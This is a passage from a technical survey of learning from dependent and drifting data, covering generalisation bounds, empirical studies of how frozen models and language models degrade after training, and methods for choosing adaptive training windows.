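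Their proof uses an imaginary game. In each round a player chooses a probability distribution over predictors and pays the chosen predictors' average loss on the current observation minus their overall expected loss. The player may use only observations that are at least d steps old. Under the mixing condition, such old information hardly helps the player find predictors that will do unusually well on the current observation. The learning algorithm under study has a different advantage, because it picks its predictor after seeing the entire record. The amount by which its loss on the record understates its expected loss equals the player's regret against it, divided by n, minus the player's average cost. This gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

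expected loss − loss on the record ≤ regret/n + φ_d + √(2d ln(1/δ)/n).

Any online learning method with low regret can serve as the player. To handle the delay, the player runs d copies of the method in rotation, so each copy plays every d-th round. For typical methods the regret term is then of order √(d/n), as if the record had n/d observations.

Here the dependence adds a single φ_d term, whereas blocking adds a β(gap) term for every block. With β(k) = exp(−k/50), a delay of 235 steps adds 0.009 to the error margin, while blocks of 235 make the blocking guarantee useless. The overall improvement is small in this example, though, since the total margin for a single fixed predictor is again about 0.13. The guarantee is considerably weaker under algebraic mixing. With r = 1, the margin shrinks like n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four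 times.

The condition still excludes the two coins. A forecast of 0.8 has an expected loss of 1.32 bits averaged over both coins, but 0.72 bits once past flips have identified the coin as the 0.8 one. This difference of 0.6 bits does not shrink as the delay grows. The main theorem also assumes stationarity, so it does not cover sources with a trend or a change point.

### Discrepancy

Kuznetsov and Mohri drop both assumptions. Instead of requiring that the past resemble the future, they include the difference between them in the bound. The *discrepancy* between two distributions is the largest difference in expected loss that any predictor in a given class has between them. In their version, each past observation gets a weight qₜ, and the weights usually sum to 1. If f(Z) is the loss of a predictor on observation Z, then

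disc(q) = sup_f { E[f(Z_{T+1}) | Z₁, …, Z_T] − Σₜ qₜ E[f(Zₜ) | Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁] }.

For a class of N predictors with losses between 0 and M, their bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every predictor in the class,

expected next loss ≤ weighted loss on the record + disc(q) + M ‖q‖ √(2 ln(N/δ)),

where ‖q‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights on s observations give ‖q‖ = 1/√s, so concentrating the weight on fewer observations increases the last term.

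Suppose a learner is 250 symbols into the second half of the two-segment stream and chooses between constant forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9. With δ = 0.05, the bound for the forecast of 0.1 is as follows, in bits:

| Weights | Loss on the record | Discrepancy | Sampling term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all 750 symbols | 2.16 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 4.18 |
| Equal on the last 250 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.04 |

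The true expected loss is 0.47 bits. The bound from the whole record is useless because no loss here can exceed 3.32 bits, while the bound from the current segment alone is loose but informative.

Discrepancy depends on the class of predictors, so it can be zero even if the source changes. Kuznetsov and Mohri describe a walker on a ring of numbered positions who steps backwards with probability p and forwards otherwise. The distribution of the walker's position may be far from its long-run distribution. But if every predictor in the class forecasts a weighted average of the two neighbouring positions, each one's expected loss is the same everywhere on the ring, and the discrepancy is zero. If p differs between positions, weighting all past moments equally generally no longer gives zero discrepancy. The learner can bring it back to zero by putting all the weight on past moments when the walker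 stood where it stands now.

The bound also applies to the two coins. It covers the expected loss given the observed history, not the loss on the coin that wasn't tossed. After a few dozen tosses, the history is practically enough to tell which coin is in use, so the discrepancy over a long run is close to zero.

The discrepancy involves the next observation, which nobody has seen. Kuznetsov and Mohri split it into two parts. The first part compares the weighted record with the last s observations, and the learner can estimate it from data. The second part compares the last s observations with the next one, and the learner has to assume that it is small. If the distribution changes by at most γ per step, measured by the largest change in the probability of any event, the second part is at most (s + 1)/2 × M × γ. For a slide from 0.9 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001, with s = 50, it is at most 0.085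 bits. Some limit of this kind is necessary, because earlier work on drift rates proved a minimum error that grows with γ.

The estimate fails when the source changes abruptly. After the first 500 symbols of the stream, the last 50 look just like the rest, so the estimated discrepancy is close to zero. But the next symbol comes from the new source, and the true discrepancy is 2.54 bits. The learner can therefore compute a bound that appears tight but is wrong.

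### Dependence and drift together

Hanneke and Yang assume mixing but allow the distribution to change, provided the changes slow down on average. They assume that β(k) is of order k⁻ʳ and that the total change over T steps is of order T^α for some α below 1. The two-segment stream meets the second condition with α = 0, since its total change is fixed. A stream that alternates every 500 steps forever does not meet it for any α below 1, because its total change is proportional to T.

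Their learner trains on widely spaced observations from the recent past. The spacing makes the observations nearly independent, and limiting how far back it looks keeps them relevant. Both the spacing and the length of the window grow over time at rates that depend only on α and r, so the learner needs no information about the size of each change. Its total excess loss, compared with the best predictor in the class at every step, is of order

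T^((3 + (2 + α)r)/(3 + 3r)).

The exponent is below 1, so the average excess goes to zero, but very slowly. With r = 1 and α = ½, the exponent is 11/12 and the average excess shrinks like T^(−1/12). After a million observations, the prescribed learner trains on every 32nd of the last 317, or 9 examples. The theorem establishes that learning is possible in the long run under these conditions, but the method it prescribes would be a poor choice for a data set of realistic size.

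Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, obtain much better rates by separating two sources of error. The *learning error*, which comes from limited data, is the difference between the trained predictor and the best predictor for the weighted mixture of past distributions. The *drift error*, which comes from changes in the source, is the difference between that best predictor and the best one for the next observation. More data from the old source does not reduce the drift error.

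Their main theorem bounds the learning error. For an unweighted record and a fixed class of simple predictors, the bound on the squared learning error, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

K/n + m²/n².

Here K is 1 plus twice the sum of the largest possible correlations at each gap, and m is the block length needed to make the blocks nearly independent. Earlier proofs gave a term of order m/n. If n is 100,000 and the correlations fall like exp(−k/50), then K is 100, m is about 500, and the old term is 0.005. The new terms are 0.001 and 0.000025. The larger one corresponds to 1,000 independent observations, so the new analysis uses information that simple blocking discards.

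The gain is larger under slow mixing. If β(k) falls like 1/k², the older bounds on the squared error shrink like n^(−2/3), while the newer bound shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with an algebraically mixing source and a constant predictor, the learning error fell at the i.i.d. rate, consistent with the theorem.

The fast rate requires a bounded loss that penalises a predictor in proportion to its squared distance from the best one, as squared error does. It also requires that two predictors that are close under one period's inputs be close under every other period's. Under slow mixing, the key assumption is that two predictors that nearly agree on average cannot disagree strongly on any single input. Constants satisfy this, as do linear functions of features that are not too close to redundant. Without this assumption, the theorem gives only the slower rate.

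None of this reduces the drift error, which Brock and Nagler describe as the unknowable part of the problem. On the two-segment stream, the average of the first 750 symbols has an expected squared learning error of only about 0.0001, because it includes so many independent symbols. But that average is near 0.63 and the current rate is 0.1, so the squared drift error is 0.28, more than 2,000 times as large. Choosing weights that balance the two errors is the problem of window choice. For a source with rare abrupt changes, theory can help with that choice only if the learner has some idea of when the last change happened or how large it was.

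### When any learner can succeed

These theorems each start from an assumption that makes the proof work. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) instead looked for the weakest assumption under which learning is possible. In his setting, the inputs may come from any source, and the correct answer is a fixed, noiseless function of the input. A learner succeeds on a source if its long-run average loss goes to zero as its training data grow, whatever that function is.

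He considered three kinds of learner. An *inductive* learner trains on the first n examples and then stops changing. A *self-adaptive* learner also stops receiving correct answers after n examples, but it keeps adjusting to new inputs. An *online* learner receives the correct answer after every prediction.

Hanneke found the exact condition for the inductive and self-adaptive kinds. For any sequence of sets of inputs in which each set is contained in the one before and no input belongs to all of them, the expected long-run share of inputs that fall in the set must go to zero along the sequence. Equivalently, for any division of the possible inputs into countably many categories, the share of later inputs from categories that never appeared during training must go to zero as the training period grows.

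Every stationary source meets the condition, including the two coins and sources that mix arbitrarily slowly. Any source with finitely many possible inputs also meets it, even if the input frequencies never converge. A source that emits serial numbers increasing by one each time violates it, because every input after training is new and the function could assign it any answer.

The condition is weaker for online learners if the number of possible inputs is infinite. For example, a shop might sell one product at a time and keep each new product twice as long as the last. A frozen model soon faces only products it has never seen. An online learner makes one mistake on each new product and then remembers the correct answer, so its share of mistakes goes to zero.

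Hanneke also asked whether one learning method could succeed on every source where success is possible. He constructed such a method for self-adaptive learners. He proved that none exists for inductive learners when the inputs come from a continuous range such as the real numbers, although each source that meets the condition has an inductive method that works for it. A learner that keeps receiving unlabelled inputs can therefore succeed without the knowledge of the source that the designers of a frozen model would need. Hanneke left the question open for online learners.

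These results concern the limit of infinite data and give no error margin for any finite amount of data. They also assume that a fixed function determines the correct answer for each input, so they cover changes in the inputs but not in the relation between input and answer. For example, they would no longer apply if the correct label for cats changed to "dog".

Hanneke also proved that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a source meets his condition for any of the three kinds of learning, even as the record grows without limit. A source whose new categories have become rare may later produce only new ones. Confidence that a source is learnable therefore has to come from knowledge of what generates the data, such as the physics of a sensor or the rules of a market.

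## Models left unchanged after training

The simplest response to a changing source is to keep using the same model. Researchers measure how this affects performance by testing models on archived data in time order. Some unchanged models perform almost as well after years of use, while others end up little better than guessing.

### Four standard models on 32 datasets

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested ridge regression (a linear model), random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. Their 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the closing prices of 11 shares, patient delays at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They left out datasets in which the quantity to predict changed abruptly. They also required every model to start out well, explaining 70% to 90% of the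 variance in that quantity.

For each of the 128 pairs of model and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random deployment date, trained the model on the preceding year, and tested it on data from some number of days later. The measure was

relative error = (mean squared error at that later date) / (mean squared error at the time of training).

A relative error of 2 means the squared error has doubled. If the variance of the answers stays the same, a model that explained 90% of it now explains 80%, and a model that explained 70% now explains 40%.

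Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. This often-quoted figure is hard to interpret because the article doesn't state how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count as degradation. (A separate analysis of two datasets uses a doubling of the squared error as its threshold.) The figure therefore doesn't show how much worse the models became, or how soon. It also doesn't estimate the proportion of deployed models that decay. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and each dataset appears in four pairs, so there are far fewer than 128 independent cases.

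The pattern of decline is more informative than the percentage. In some pairs the error grew slowly, at most linearly, and occasionally fell again. In others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same dataset. Sometimes the median error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad cases widened. A developer who monitors only the average would miss this. Errors in some airport and hospital data also followed a yearly cycle, even though the predicted quantities had no obvious seasonal pattern. Training on three months of weather data instead of a full year made such cycles stronger and their peaks higher.

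Vela and colleagues found that some models failed on data that looked steady, while others coped with visible drift. This shows that plots of the answers are a poor guide to which models will fail, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that the ageing of models is a separate phenomenon from drift. On a stationary, mixing source, a frozen model's expected loss can rise soon after training, as new data stop resembling the last of the training data, but it then levels off. If the error keeps growing for years, the source has probably changed in a way that the plots don't reveal, such as in the relation between inputs and answers.

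### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled five datasets with six classification tasks. They trained models on the earlier years and tested them both on held-out examples from those years and on examples from later years. With plain training, which simply minimises the average loss on all the training data, the results were:

| Task | Years covered | Same-period score | Later score | Drop (points) |
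|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in US school portraits (Yearbook) | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Subject category of scientific preprints | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

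The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for death in hospital. That score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 50. (I.e. a drop from 91 to 73 loses almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.)

The average drop is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the same-period score. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, more than these plain-training results imply. Neither figure is an estimate of how much a typical model declines, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They also excluded sudden changes.

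They then tried twelve alternatives to plain training, many of them designed for changing data. Some look for features that predict equally well in every past time window, and others train on the periods in order or average the weights from several stages of training. No method was consistently better than plain training, and the best alternative differed between tasks. The best one for each task gained about 5 points on four tasks, less than 1 point on headlines and nothing on satellite images. Elastic weight consolidation, which trains on the periods in order while limiting changes to weights that mattered for earlier ones, did best on readmission and preprints, but it scored at least 10 points below plain training on satellite images and deaths in hospital.

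A developer would therefore have to know in advance which method suits the coming change. Some of the gains may also be noise, since with plain training, the score for predicting deaths in hospital on later data had a standard deviation of 9 points across three training runs. These methods also have a basic limitation, because a feature that worked equally well in every past decade may stop working in the next.

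### Harder data or an outdated model

A model may score lower on later data because that data is harder for every model, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model is out of date. Suppose a coin's probability of a one changes from 0.9 to 0.6. The expected loss of a frozen forecast of 0.9 rises from 0.47 to 1.42 bits per toss. Even a forecast of 0.6 would have an expected loss of 0.97 bits on the new coin. So about 0.50 bits of the rise come from the coin becoming less predictable, and the other 0.45 come from the outdated forecast.

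Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, a workshop paper, try to separate the two on real data. They compare the old model with one trained on the period that the test data come from. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t, then the share of achievable accuracy that the old model keeps is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

capped at 1. Their *Temporal Adaptation Score* applies the same idea to several later periods together, dividing the old model's average accuracy by the average accuracy of the models trained on each of those periods.

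On Yearbook, one model trained on data up to about 1970 was about 99% accurate on the same period and 77% accurate on later years. Its Temporal Adaptation Score was about 90%, which implies that models trained on the later years averaged about 86%. Roughly 13 of the 22 points lost would then come from harder portraits, and 9 from the model's age. Iovine and colleagues also plotted image features by decade and found that the male and female portraits overlapped more over time, which fits this explanation. Yao and colleagues had attributed the drops in Wild-Time to the change in distribution, not to a difference in difficulty.

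On the satellite images, more of the decline seems to come from outdated models. Models with plain training scored about 32% on images from the same period as their training data and 26% on later images, with a Temporal Adaptation Score of about 75%.

The correction depends on how well the comparison model was trained. Yearbook has about 400 usable portraits per year on average. If a model trained for a given year does poorly because it has seen too few examples, the old model will look better than it is. Capping the ratio at 1 also hides cases in which the old model beats the new one. When there are only two possible answers, a ratio of accuracies overstates how well the old model does, because guessing gets about half of them right. The 1970 model kept 90% of the achievable accuracy, but only about three quarters of the achievable advantage over guessing.

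Iovine and colleagues also propose two measures of how long a model lasts. The *Stability Horizon* is the longest time after training at which the model still reaches a chosen share of the comparator's accuracy. It averaged 4.5 years for plain training on satellite images, but the chosen share was a lenient 60%, which a model could reach with an accuracy of only about 19%. The *Drift Horizon* is the time until accumulated changes in accuracy pass a threshold. It doesn't divide by the comparator's accuracy, so an outdated model and harder data can produce the same result. All of these measures require correct answers from the later periods, so developers can only calculate them in hindsight.

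### Which models lose most

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compares 21 image models on the Yearbook portraits, training each on all portraits up to each of a series of cut-off dates. Two convolutional networks, which detect local patterns anywhere in an image, scored about 93% on portraits from the training period and 79% on later ones. A small network that ignores the layout of the image fell less, from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their own period most closely lose accuracy fastest, because details such as hairstyles change first.

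The simple network started closer to the 50% accuracy of guessing, though, so it had less accuracy to lose. The convolutional networks lost about 32% of their advantage over guessing, and the simple network lost about 37%. The convolutional networks also remained much more accurate on average over the later years, although the difference disappeared in the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing. A developer who chose the model with the smallest decline would therefore have had the less accurate model for most of the period.

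Models built on pretrained image encoders, with only a final layer trained on the portraits, lost 8 to 10 points. The encoders were trained on large modern image collections, so a model with a cut-off of 1950 could benefit from images made decades later. This is therefore not a strict test of predicting the future.

Time-ordered tests used to be rare for tables of records, such as customer or order data. *TabReD* (2024) found 53 datasets that might have drifted over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time-ordered split. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) describes how, on the benchmark that TabReD introduced to fill this gap, models that predict from the most similar past records lost much of the advantage they have on shuffled data. Ordinary neural networks were less affected.

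Cai and Ye traced part of the problem to the common practice of holding back the most recent data to choose between versions of a model, which leaves the training set out of date before deployment. When they instead split the data from before deployment at random, so that training included some of the newest records, accuracy on later data improved. The final test still used only later data, so this result doesn't conflict with the case against random test splits. Because the random split gave unstable results, they designed a time-ordered split that also trains on recent records and performs about as well.

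Newer *tabular foundation models* take labelled examples as input and predict without further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested them on changes in label frequencies, socioeconomic group and location, but such tests can't replace a test on changes over time.

### Language models after their cut-off

A language model's *training cut-off* is the date of the latest text in its training data. The model lacks facts about later events, and it may also be worse at predicting the wording and content of new text in general.

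*Missing facts* cause a fairly sharp drop in accuracy. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models from several developers on notable world events. Accuracy was roughly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for those from 2023 to 2025, consistent with the models' training cut-offs. Most models also refused more often to answer questions about the later events. The models would have failed the same questions on the day they were released, so they had not deteriorated.

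Changed facts are more troublesome than missing ones because the model has learned an answer that used to be right. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper about questions on statutes, describes an earlier test of eight language models on medical questions. Accuracy fell sharply when new evidence had changed the correct answer, and the models often gave the old one. The suggested reason is that older literature dominates the training data. If so, a model can give an outdated answer even when the newer evidence appeared before its training cut-off.

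*Retrieval* means searching for current documents and adding them to the model's prompt. It can supply facts that the model lacks, but it closes the gap only on questions for which the search finds the right document and the model relies on it instead of on what it learned in training. A search that returns a repealed statute would leave the answer just as outdated. How much retrieval helps depends on the search system and the documents as well as on the model, so no single figure applies to every case. Tests of the model alone measure the gap without retrieval and don't show how much of it retrieval would close.

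Unchanged models also get worse at predicting new text, but more gradually. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger doesn't fix this by itself. In an example from *Temporal Generalization* (2025), a model trained on past news had a *perplexity* 30% higher on text from later months than a model adapted to more recent data. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss per token (a word or piece of a word), so the difference is 0.38 bits per token.

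Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect while correcting for how hard each year's text is. For every year in three large collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters. They then tested each model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss on year t of the model trained on year s, their measure is

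excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

The model's regret is its excess loss over a comparator trained on the test year. This regret was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was also larger when the model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one, as in deployment, than the other way round.

These results come from small models, each trained on a single year of text, so the effect may differ in size for large models trained on many years of text. Part of the change in the data comes from how the text was collected. In 2017, Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the others. Users' requests may also not change in the same way as a model's training data.

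### Frozen models that did not decline

In Vela and colleagues' experiments, the error of some models of hospital and weather data barely changed for several years. The hospital data had outliers and a downward drift, and the weather data had strong seasons, but the models had captured enough of each process to handle these patterns. Performance can also improve again after declining. Yao and colleagues found that models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on portraits from 1981 to 1986.

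Holzinger and Colletti found little decline when models sorted scientific papers into seven broad subjects. Most models had an AUC of 97 to 98 on papers from the training period and lost only about 3 points on later ones. The subjects are easy to tell apart, and the text encoder's pretraining had already covered most of the vocabulary. As with the portraits, the pretraining data may have included text written after some of the cut-offs. In Wild-Time, by contrast, models had to choose among 172 categories from the title alone, and accuracy fell by 8 points.

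Large language models can also do as well on material from after their training cut-off as on older material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 reasoning questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models, with cut-offs between October 2023 and January 2025, scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cut-offs (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8). The questions themselves contain the new material, and solving them mostly requires skills that the models already have. Zhang and colleagues can't fully explain the improvement, but suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier.

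The form of the question made a large difference. When models instead had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, most scores fell after the cut-off. In one set of these tests, graded by a language model, three models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points. Similarly, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on programming problems from after their cut-offs, but the clear decline disappeared once a language model had reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

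One explanation is that the models remembered the original wording of older questions. If so, their scores from before the cut-off were too high, and the later fall was partly a return to their real ability. This is another reason why a falling score is ambiguous. Dividing by the score of a newly trained model would not remove this ambiguity, because that model may have memorised the newer questions. Rewording is also an imperfect check because it can change how hard a question is. On multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, rewording reduced GPT-4o mini's drop only from 7.6 points to 5.0, perhaps because it cannot supply a fact the model never saw.

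Even within one model, whether performance improves or worsens on more recent material depends on the task. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, without search or other tools. On questions about news from 2007 to 2020, both versions did better on more recent years. On a task of matching citations to scientific papers from 2012 to 2025, both did worse on more recent years. The citation task itself may have become harder, because the models had to choose among all the works a paper cites, and longer reference lists would mean more options.

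Someone deciding whether to keep a frozen model would benefit from knowing how it will score next year. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets and found that the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's. Using it instead of the average of all past years reduced the prediction error by about a third. On a benchmark of programming problems, predicting the next month's result from a 12-month-old score produced more than twice the error of using a one-month-old score. Forecasts that took time into account also roughly halved how often a developer would choose a model more than two points worse than the best available.

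## Learning from a window of recent data

A frozen model goes out of date, and a learner that weights its whole record equally adapts too slowly. A compromise is to train on a *window* of only the last r observations. On the two-segment stream, a KT estimator that counts only the last 30 symbols has a regret of just under 50 bits against the known source, compared with 536 bits for one that counts everything. About half of the regret comes from the change, because the old symbols take 30 steps to leave the window. Most of the rest comes from estimating a probability from only 30 symbols. With a window of 250 symbols, the regret is about 190 bits, nearly all of it from the change. The best window length therefore depends on how quickly the source changes, which is usually unknown.

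### Sampling error and drift error

Suppose the observations are independent and the source changes by at most D per step, measured by discrepancy (the largest difference in expected loss over the class of predictors). A learner trains on the last r observations, and the goal is to do almost as well as the best predictor in the class for the current source. Two errors limit how close the learner can get.

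- **Sampling error.** The average loss of a predictor on r observations differs from its expected loss by chance. For a class of complexity d, the largest such difference is of order √(d/r). Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. A linear classifier with nine features and a constant term has d = 10.
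- **Drift error.** An observation from k steps ago comes from a distribution that differs from the current one by at most k × D. Over the whole window, the error from outdated observations is at most D × r.

Ignoring constant factors, the total is

error ≤ √(d/r) + D·r.

The first term falls as r grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the error there:

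r = (d/(4D²))^(1/3), error ≤ 3(dD/4)^(1/3) ≈ 1.9 (dD)^(1/3).

For d = 10 and D = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 observations:

| Window | Sampling error | Drift error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 10.000 | 10.01 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last two bounds rule nothing out. Training on 100,000 observations might still work well, for example if the source moves back and forth instead of steadily away, but the assumptions don't guarantee it.

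A longer record doesn't reduce the error below 0.19, since the learner should ignore most of it. Collecting data more often helps, because the source then changes less between observations. But the bound depends on the cube root of D, so halving D reduces it by only 21%, and cutting it in half requires D to fall to an eighth of its value. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, review work from the 1990s proving that no method can improve on the order (dD)^(1/3) in the worst case.

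A window gives equal weight to the observations in it and no weight to older ones. Exponential smoothing reduces the weight of each observation by a fixed percentage per step. Brock and Nagler's theory covers both methods using the *effective sample size*, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Weights that shrink by 1% per step have an effective sample size of 199, however long the record is. Their bound on the learning error holds for all the weightings being considered at once, so a developer can choose a window by testing several on past data without invalidating this bound.

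### Faster rates with perfect predictors or bounded noise

The error is smaller if some predictor in the class is perfect at every step, though not necessarily the same one each time. On a stationary source, a predictor with error rate e has only a (1 − e)^r chance of making no mistakes on r examples, so the learner can quickly rule out bad predictors. The sampling error then falls to order d/r, apart from a logarithmic factor. Minimising d/r + D·r gives a window of √(d/D) and a bound of 2√(dD). In the example, the window is 316 observations and the bound is 0.063, a third of the earlier bound.

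*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) also gives a way to choose the window in this case without knowing D. In the best window, the predictor that is currently perfect makes about D·r²/2 = d/2 mistakes on past examples, or about five in 316, because earlier rules produced some of the answers. The learner therefore extends the window while some predictor keeps its mistakes to around d, with a logarithmic allowance. This doesn't work when labels are noisy, because the number of mistakes no longer reflects how far the rule has moved.

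Most real labels are noisy, but the noise may have a limit. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied linear classifiers, or *halfspaces*, which label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. Under *Massart noise*, the probability that a label is wrong can vary between inputs but is never more than η, which is below ½. They proved that the lowest achievable excess error is of order √(dD/(1 − 2η)), up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed η, the error therefore grows with drift at the same rate as it would without noise.

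However, the method that achieves this rate can take exponential time. Ma and colleagues also designed a fast algorithm for inputs that stay at least a distance γ from the boundary. Its error is at most about η + D^(1/3)/γ, which again depends on the cube root of D. Their proof, which covers a broad family of algorithms and relies on a conjecture for the rest, suggests that no fast algorithm can avoid the cube root, even if every label has the same chance of being wrong. With D = 0.0001, √D is 0.01 and D^(1/3) is 0.046, so limited computing time could add more error than the noise does.

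The fast algorithm also needs to know D, which determines how many examples it uses for each update. For D = 0.0001, the formula gives about 8,550 examples. The source could change by more than 0.8 over that many steps, so the guarantee is informative only when drift is much slower.

### Choosing the window from the data

Nobody tells a deployed system its drift rate, and estimating it directly is often impossible because each distribution supplies only one observation. Mazzetto and Upfal solved this problem, which Hanneke and Yang had left open, by asking whether a longer window would help. Their method works as follows:

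1. Start with a window of r = 1, the latest observation.
2. For every predictor in the class, compare its average loss on the last r observations with its average loss on the last 2r. The largest difference is the *disagreement* between the two windows.
3. If the disagreement is at most 4S(r), double r and return to step 2. S(r) is a limit on the sampling error that shrinks roughly like 1/√r.
4. If the disagreement is larger, or the record contains fewer than 2r observations, stop and train on the last r.

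Doubling the window reduces the sampling error by about 29%. If the original and doubled windows give similar results, the older data can't add much drift error, so the longer window is worth using. If the results differ by more than sampling noise can explain, some distribution in the longer window must differ substantially from the current one.

On the two-segment stream, 256 symbols after the change, the quantity to compare can simply be the share of ones. With an illustrative threshold of 2/√r, the typical values are:

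| r | Share in last r | Share in last 2r | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.125 |

The method stops at r = 256, which is exactly the new segment.

For classifiers, computing the disagreement requires searching the entire class. Mazzetto and Upfal do this by reversing the labels of the newer r examples, keeping those of the older r, and training on all 2r. A classifier that fits this altered data perfectly is always right on the older half and always wrong on the newer half, which gives the maximum disagreement of ½. If no classifier beats guessing on this data, the disagreement is zero. For many classes, finding the best fit exactly takes too long. An approximation within a factor of α worsens the guarantee by a factor of up to about α².

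The resulting error is no worse than the bound for the best window, up to a constant factor and a very small logarithmic term. If the drift is at most D per step, the method therefore achieves an error of order (dD)^(1/3) without knowing D. When the source doesn't change at all, the method uses at least half of the record and its error goes to zero as data accumulate, whereas a learner that assumes D = 0.0001 would keep using 630 observations. The method can also do better than a learner that knows D exactly. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a source that changes by D at every step but keeps returning, so it is never further than D from its current state. Their method can use the whole record, while a window based on D would be needlessly short.

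The proof multiplies the sampling error by a constant factor of 21, which raises the bound for d = 10 and D = 0.0001 to at least 1.4 for any window size. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales, but gives no useful limit on it for these values.

The threshold in the proof is also much looser than 2/√r. At 95% confidence, the method would need 2,048 symbols from each segment to detect the change from 0.9 to 0.1, even if it compares only the share of ones. A developer could use a tighter threshold, but the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) partly addresses this by estimating the sampling error from the data instead of using a worst-case limit, which gives tighter bounds when the distribution is simpler than the worst case.

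### Where adaptive windows fail

An adaptive window must be continuous and end at the present, so it can't skip irrelevant periods. If a source alternates between two states every 500 steps, the data from 700 steps ago may be what the learner needs, but a window that reaches them also includes hundreds of symbols from the other state. With a tight threshold, the method repeatedly discards what it has learned about both states. With the threshold in the proof, the window never stops growing, because the disagreement at r = 512 is only about 0.4, below the threshold of 0.72, and at greater lengths both windows contain similar amounts of each state. The method therefore ends up using most or all of the record and forecasting near 0.5, like the ordinary KT estimator.

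A change shortly before the prediction is harder to handle because almost no relevant data exist. For d = 10, a window of 40 new observations has a sampling error of order 0.5. Even the illustrative threshold of 2/√r is about 0.32 at that length, so the method would miss many changes. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general. For any limits on how far the source may have moved at each point in the past, some sequence of distributions gives every learner an error of the same order as the best window's bound, with probability at least 1/8.

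The method also assumes independent observations. In data such as hourly temperatures, a long run of warm hours can make neighbouring windows differ, so a threshold set for independent data may make the method stop too early.

### Keeping changes at several timescales

A window treats the source as roughly constant over its length. This wastes data when the source follows a smooth trend, because even a short window contains outdated values. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses *wavelets* instead. The simplest, Haar wavelets, describe a record by its overall average and the differences between neighbouring blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more observations. The method shrinks all these differences, sets those below a noise threshold to zero, and reconstructs the latest value from what remains. Other wavelets can represent slopes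 and curves with few terms.

Like Mazzetto and Upfal's method, the Haar version does not require the drift rate, and it matches their guarantee up to logarithmic factors. When Baby and colleagues applied it to classification, they needed to train only once, whereas Mazzetto and Upfal's method trains each time the window doubles.

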